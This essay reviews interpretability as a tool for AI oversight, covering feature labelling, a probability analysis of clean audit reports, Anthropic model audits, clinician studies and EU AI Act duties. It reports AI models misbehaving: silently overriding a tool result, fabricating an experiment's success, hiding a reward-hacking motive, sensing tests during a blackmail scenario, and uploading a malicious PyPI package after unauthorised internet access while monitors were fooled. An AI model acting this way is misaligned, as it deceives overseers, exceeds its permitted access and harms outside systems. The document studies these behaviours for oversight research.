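A repeat of the comparison used ten groups of similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. With only the text that most activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words each feature promoted and the later features it influenced improved the score to 0.355. These results are preliminary and come from a small sample, but they suggest that the usual evidence for a label is a poor guide to what a feature does.

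Pierucci and colleagues propose this order of work as a general method. They distinguish designating a structure, which takes only a code number and a procedure for finding it, from interpreting it. Before anyone suggests a name, researchers would check that different methods find the structure and that an equally large disturbance elsewhere doesn't have the same effects. They would then test possible labels, and would keep the structure in the records even if nobody could name it.

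The tests still have limits if the naming comes later. Someone has to think of the labels to compare, so a wrong label can pass every test if nobody thinks of a better one. The tests will also miss an unknown feature that accompanies the concept in every test input, even if the edits are perfect. Inputs from a new source can expose some of these correlations, because features that always occur together in one collection may occur separately in another. But no finite set of inputs can rule out every other description of what the model uses.

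## What follows for oversight

Someone who has to decide whether to release a model, or whether to accept its diagnosis, can't test every possible label for what it does. They usually work from a short account of what the model relies on. The worry about such accounts runs as follows:

1. Overseers act on accounts that name what drives a model's behaviour.
2. The names come from categories people can already state, such as "deception" or "power seeking".
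3. What drives a behaviour may lie outside those categories.
4. Nothing in the account shows when this has happened.
5. A report that finds no problem is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Pierucci and colleagues emphasise that a scenario designed to test for self-preservation can show that a model acts to preserve itself without showing that the model represents its situation in those terms. They ask whether the dangerous properties that evaluators test for include everything that matters to a model's behaviour. They still regard the familiar categories as indispensable.

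However, overseers also run the model and watch what it does, so they don't rely on explanations in human concepts alone. A test of whether a model deletes files works whatever concepts the model uses internally. Any harm that people care about must at some point have effects they can describe. But a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to set up.

Researchers can also add to the vocabulary when they find something unexpected, as they did with the blue padding around aeroplane pictures. But somebody still has to recognise an unfamiliar description as a sign of danger.

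There is also little evidence so far that important behaviour depends on distinctions beyond human concepts. But the argument doesn't depend on such distinctions, because a tool that works from a list will equally miss a problem that people could easily name but haven't yet put on the list.

Some methods measure how much they leave unexplained, but an average can hide the rare behaviour that overseers most want to know about.

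### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models (10%) have a hidden problem. Suppose also that a tool finds 80% of the problems people can name and none of the others, with no false alarms.

| Problems people can name | Found | Missed | Probability of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 20 | 20/920 = 2.2% |
| Half | 40 | 60 | 60/960 = 6.3% |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100/1,000 = 10% |

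In general, if *p* is the initial probability, *d* the share of nameable problems that the tool finds and *s* the share of problems that are nameable, a clean report changes the probability to

p(1 − ds) / (1 − pds)

A better tool helps only up to a point. If half the problems are nameable and the tool finds all the nameable ones, 50 problems remain among 950 clean reports, or 5.3%. Adding more tools with the same vocabulary can't lower that figure further, but a different kind of evidence, such as a test of behaviour, can. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *s*.

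A positive finding, by contrast, would be certain to be right if the tool raised no false alarms. More realistically, the tool might also wrongly flag 5% of the 900 sound models, or 45. If half the problems are nameable, it correctly flags 40 models, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of having a problem. If a second, independent check confirms 90% of the real problems and 5% of the false alarms, 36 real problems and about two false alarms remain, so a model with a confirmed flag has a 94% chance of having a problem. If all problems were nameable, that chance would be 97%.

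Overseers will miss some problems because people can't name them, but this hardly affects how much they can trust a finding that has passed a good check. The check does have to be independent, because a second model that reads the same false description and agrees with it adds very little evidence.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Researchers could check some findings from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 well, and others only in part. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read their natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations and found references to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the Russian reply did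 not depend on that word.

The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while other foreign languages were almost absent. The model seemed to treat small cues as signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that its training data included prompts translated into English but paired with responses left in the original language, and later found such data.

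The descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look for faulty training data, and those data exist even if some details of the descriptions were wrong. The researchers would have to retrain the model without the faulty examples to measure how much of the behaviour those examples caused.

In another case, the word "deception" could easily have misled auditors who searched the descriptions for it and looked no further. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. Some of the descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A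 separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this. The model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool, and that answer influenced its output more than the tool's did.

The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning them. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one scenario, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never raised the possibility of a test. But a description of its activations included the words "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

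No record exists of what the model took the situation to be, so the researchers could not check the descriptions directly. Instead, they changed things that should make a model more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

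Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often explanations indicated that the model suspected it was being tested. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% on a standard set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations. The model never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding transcripts.

The researchers also rewrote prompts from eleven tests to seem more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. Finally, they changed the model's activations using a direction that separates prompts about being tested from similar prompts that don't mention it. Adding the direction raised the rate in all six tests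 they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

These checks show that the descriptions respond to something connected with tests, but not that the model had concluded it was being tested. Rewriting a prompt to be more realistic changes how it looks as well as what a model might infer from it. Steering puts test-related information into the activations that the autoencoder then describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the expected direction, and warn against reading 20% as the model's own estimate or as the share of time it suspects a test.

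The measure also missed clear cases. In the blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and it did so more often than the descriptions indicated. The sampled tokens rarely fell near those remarks, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to them didn't mention a test. The tool can therefore fail to detect suspicion that the model has stated in the transcript.

Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide this. AI auditors with access to the written descriptions identified this motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. With other tools, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not the motive that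 connected them.

If a tool found hidden problems only 15% of the time, a clean report would lower the 10% probability in the earlier example to just 8.6%. One planted motive is a poor basis for estimating a general detection rate, but the result shows that a method can be much better than its rivals and still provide little reassurance when it finds nothing.

### Later audits in 2026

By September, Anthropic had automated part of this work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an AI investigator that looked for discrepancies between transcripts and written descriptions of the model's activations. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. Anthropic had audited Claude Opus 5 the same way.

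In one coding session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a game and claimed that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs. The transcript is enough to confirm that this was false, because the model had no way to run code. The evidence that the model registered the claim as false comes from the descriptions, which referred to "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

The system card lists ten kinds of behaviour the investigator found, such as leaving out a caveat that the model treated as important, or acting as if a user had approved something when they hadn't. Anthropic judged that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern. But behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts, most of which came from an early version of the model. The search could therefore help explain suspicious behaviour, but it was poorly suited to finding problems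 that the monitoring had missed.

A harder case comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

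In July, Anthropic largely accepted that account and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that it shouldn't have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked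 for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

The explanation "it thought it was in a simulation" therefore comes close to being an imposed category. It is familiar, and the model offered it repeatedly, but large changes in what the model wrote about the simulation made little difference to what it did. The explanation isn't entirely wrong, since an unambiguous message stopped the original plan.

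Reading the activations added less than the replays did. In 234 actions, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but in 44 of these (19%) the written descriptions of its activations indicated that the environment was real. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the descriptions indicate this by mistake. When the investigators asked the model whether it was causing real harm, 4% of its denials came with repeated signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it was safe to continue, so the phrase may just describe that text. Anthropic calls the results from activations inconclusive on their own.

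It puts the most trust in a model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is reasonable, but the July mistake came from this kind of evidence.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The testers had never set a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. A wider range of test situations might have filled that gap. A lack of concepts doesn't seem to have been the problem, since earlier system cards had already described milder forms of the two faults that the investigators identified, biased reasoning and recklessness.

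### How well people use explanations

Explanations can help specialists find faults in a model. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were accurate on images from the same sources as their training data, but much less accurate on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps and computer-altered X-rays pointed to cues such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. The researchers warned that testing at a new hospital may not reveal such shortcuts, because the same cues can work there too. They argued that doctors should not use these systems until someone has examined them with explanation tools.

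People who are only deciding whether to accept an answer seem to benefit less from explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made participants more inclined to trust the classifier's predictions, even wrong ones, and were not distinctive enough to help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

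Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) had 457 clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When heatmaps accompanied those predictions, the drop was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

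AI models now do some of the oversight, and plausible explanations can mislead them too. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A model might also mislead its overseers deliberately, which would make a reassuring explanation even harder to trust.

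### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

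Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain clearly and meaningfully what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Neither article explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful in the technical sense or sets a test for faithfulness. Article 14 comes closer, because overseers can hardly interpret an output correctly if the explanation misdescribes the system. But it requires effective oversight, not an account of the internal computation, and mentions interpretation tools only as a possible aid.

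Article 86 of the EU AI Act emphasizes explanations that people can understand and use. A bank could arguably comply by telling an applicant that an automated credit score counted heavily against them, without explaining how the model produced the score. An explanation that cited the wrong factors would hardly be meaningful, but the article provides no method for checking whether the cited factors are correct.

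EU data protection law goes somewhat further. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people subject to automated decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A merely plausible explanation would not meet that standard, although the court did not require companies to disclose a complex formula.

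In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for amending the Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

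Some products may also face narrower duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, includes a new clause that allows limits on Article 14 and several other requirements where existing product law gives equivalent or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems have been postponed, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

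### Assurance, leads or neither

Researchers disagree about how much weight overseers should put on interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared mature interpretability tools to a brain scan that could reveal many kinds of fault. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. If a tool could do that, a clean report would provide real assurance, but the results published in 2026 fall far short of that goal.

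In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost in full. They recommend working on concrete problems, measuring progress on tasks with clear results, and trying simple methods first. Under this approach, an explanation is a lead to check. The Russian replies are a good example of how that can work.

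Others consider explanations a poor basis for oversight. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods can't reassure a doctor or patient about an individual decision, and that thorough validation of the system offers better protection. The case of the clinicians misled by a biased model supports their concern. But validation also has gaps. The X-ray shortcuts may work equally well in a new hospital, so testing there may not reveal them, and Anthropic's behavioural tests did not predict the PyPI incident.

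Treating explanations as leads requires the least of them, and it fits the difference between positive and negative findings in the probability example. But this approach gives an overseer no guidance when there are no leads. In that case, "no problems found" is much less useful than a report that states which problems and situations the auditors tested, how often their tools found comparable problems planted in other models, and how much of the behaviour the auditors could not explain.
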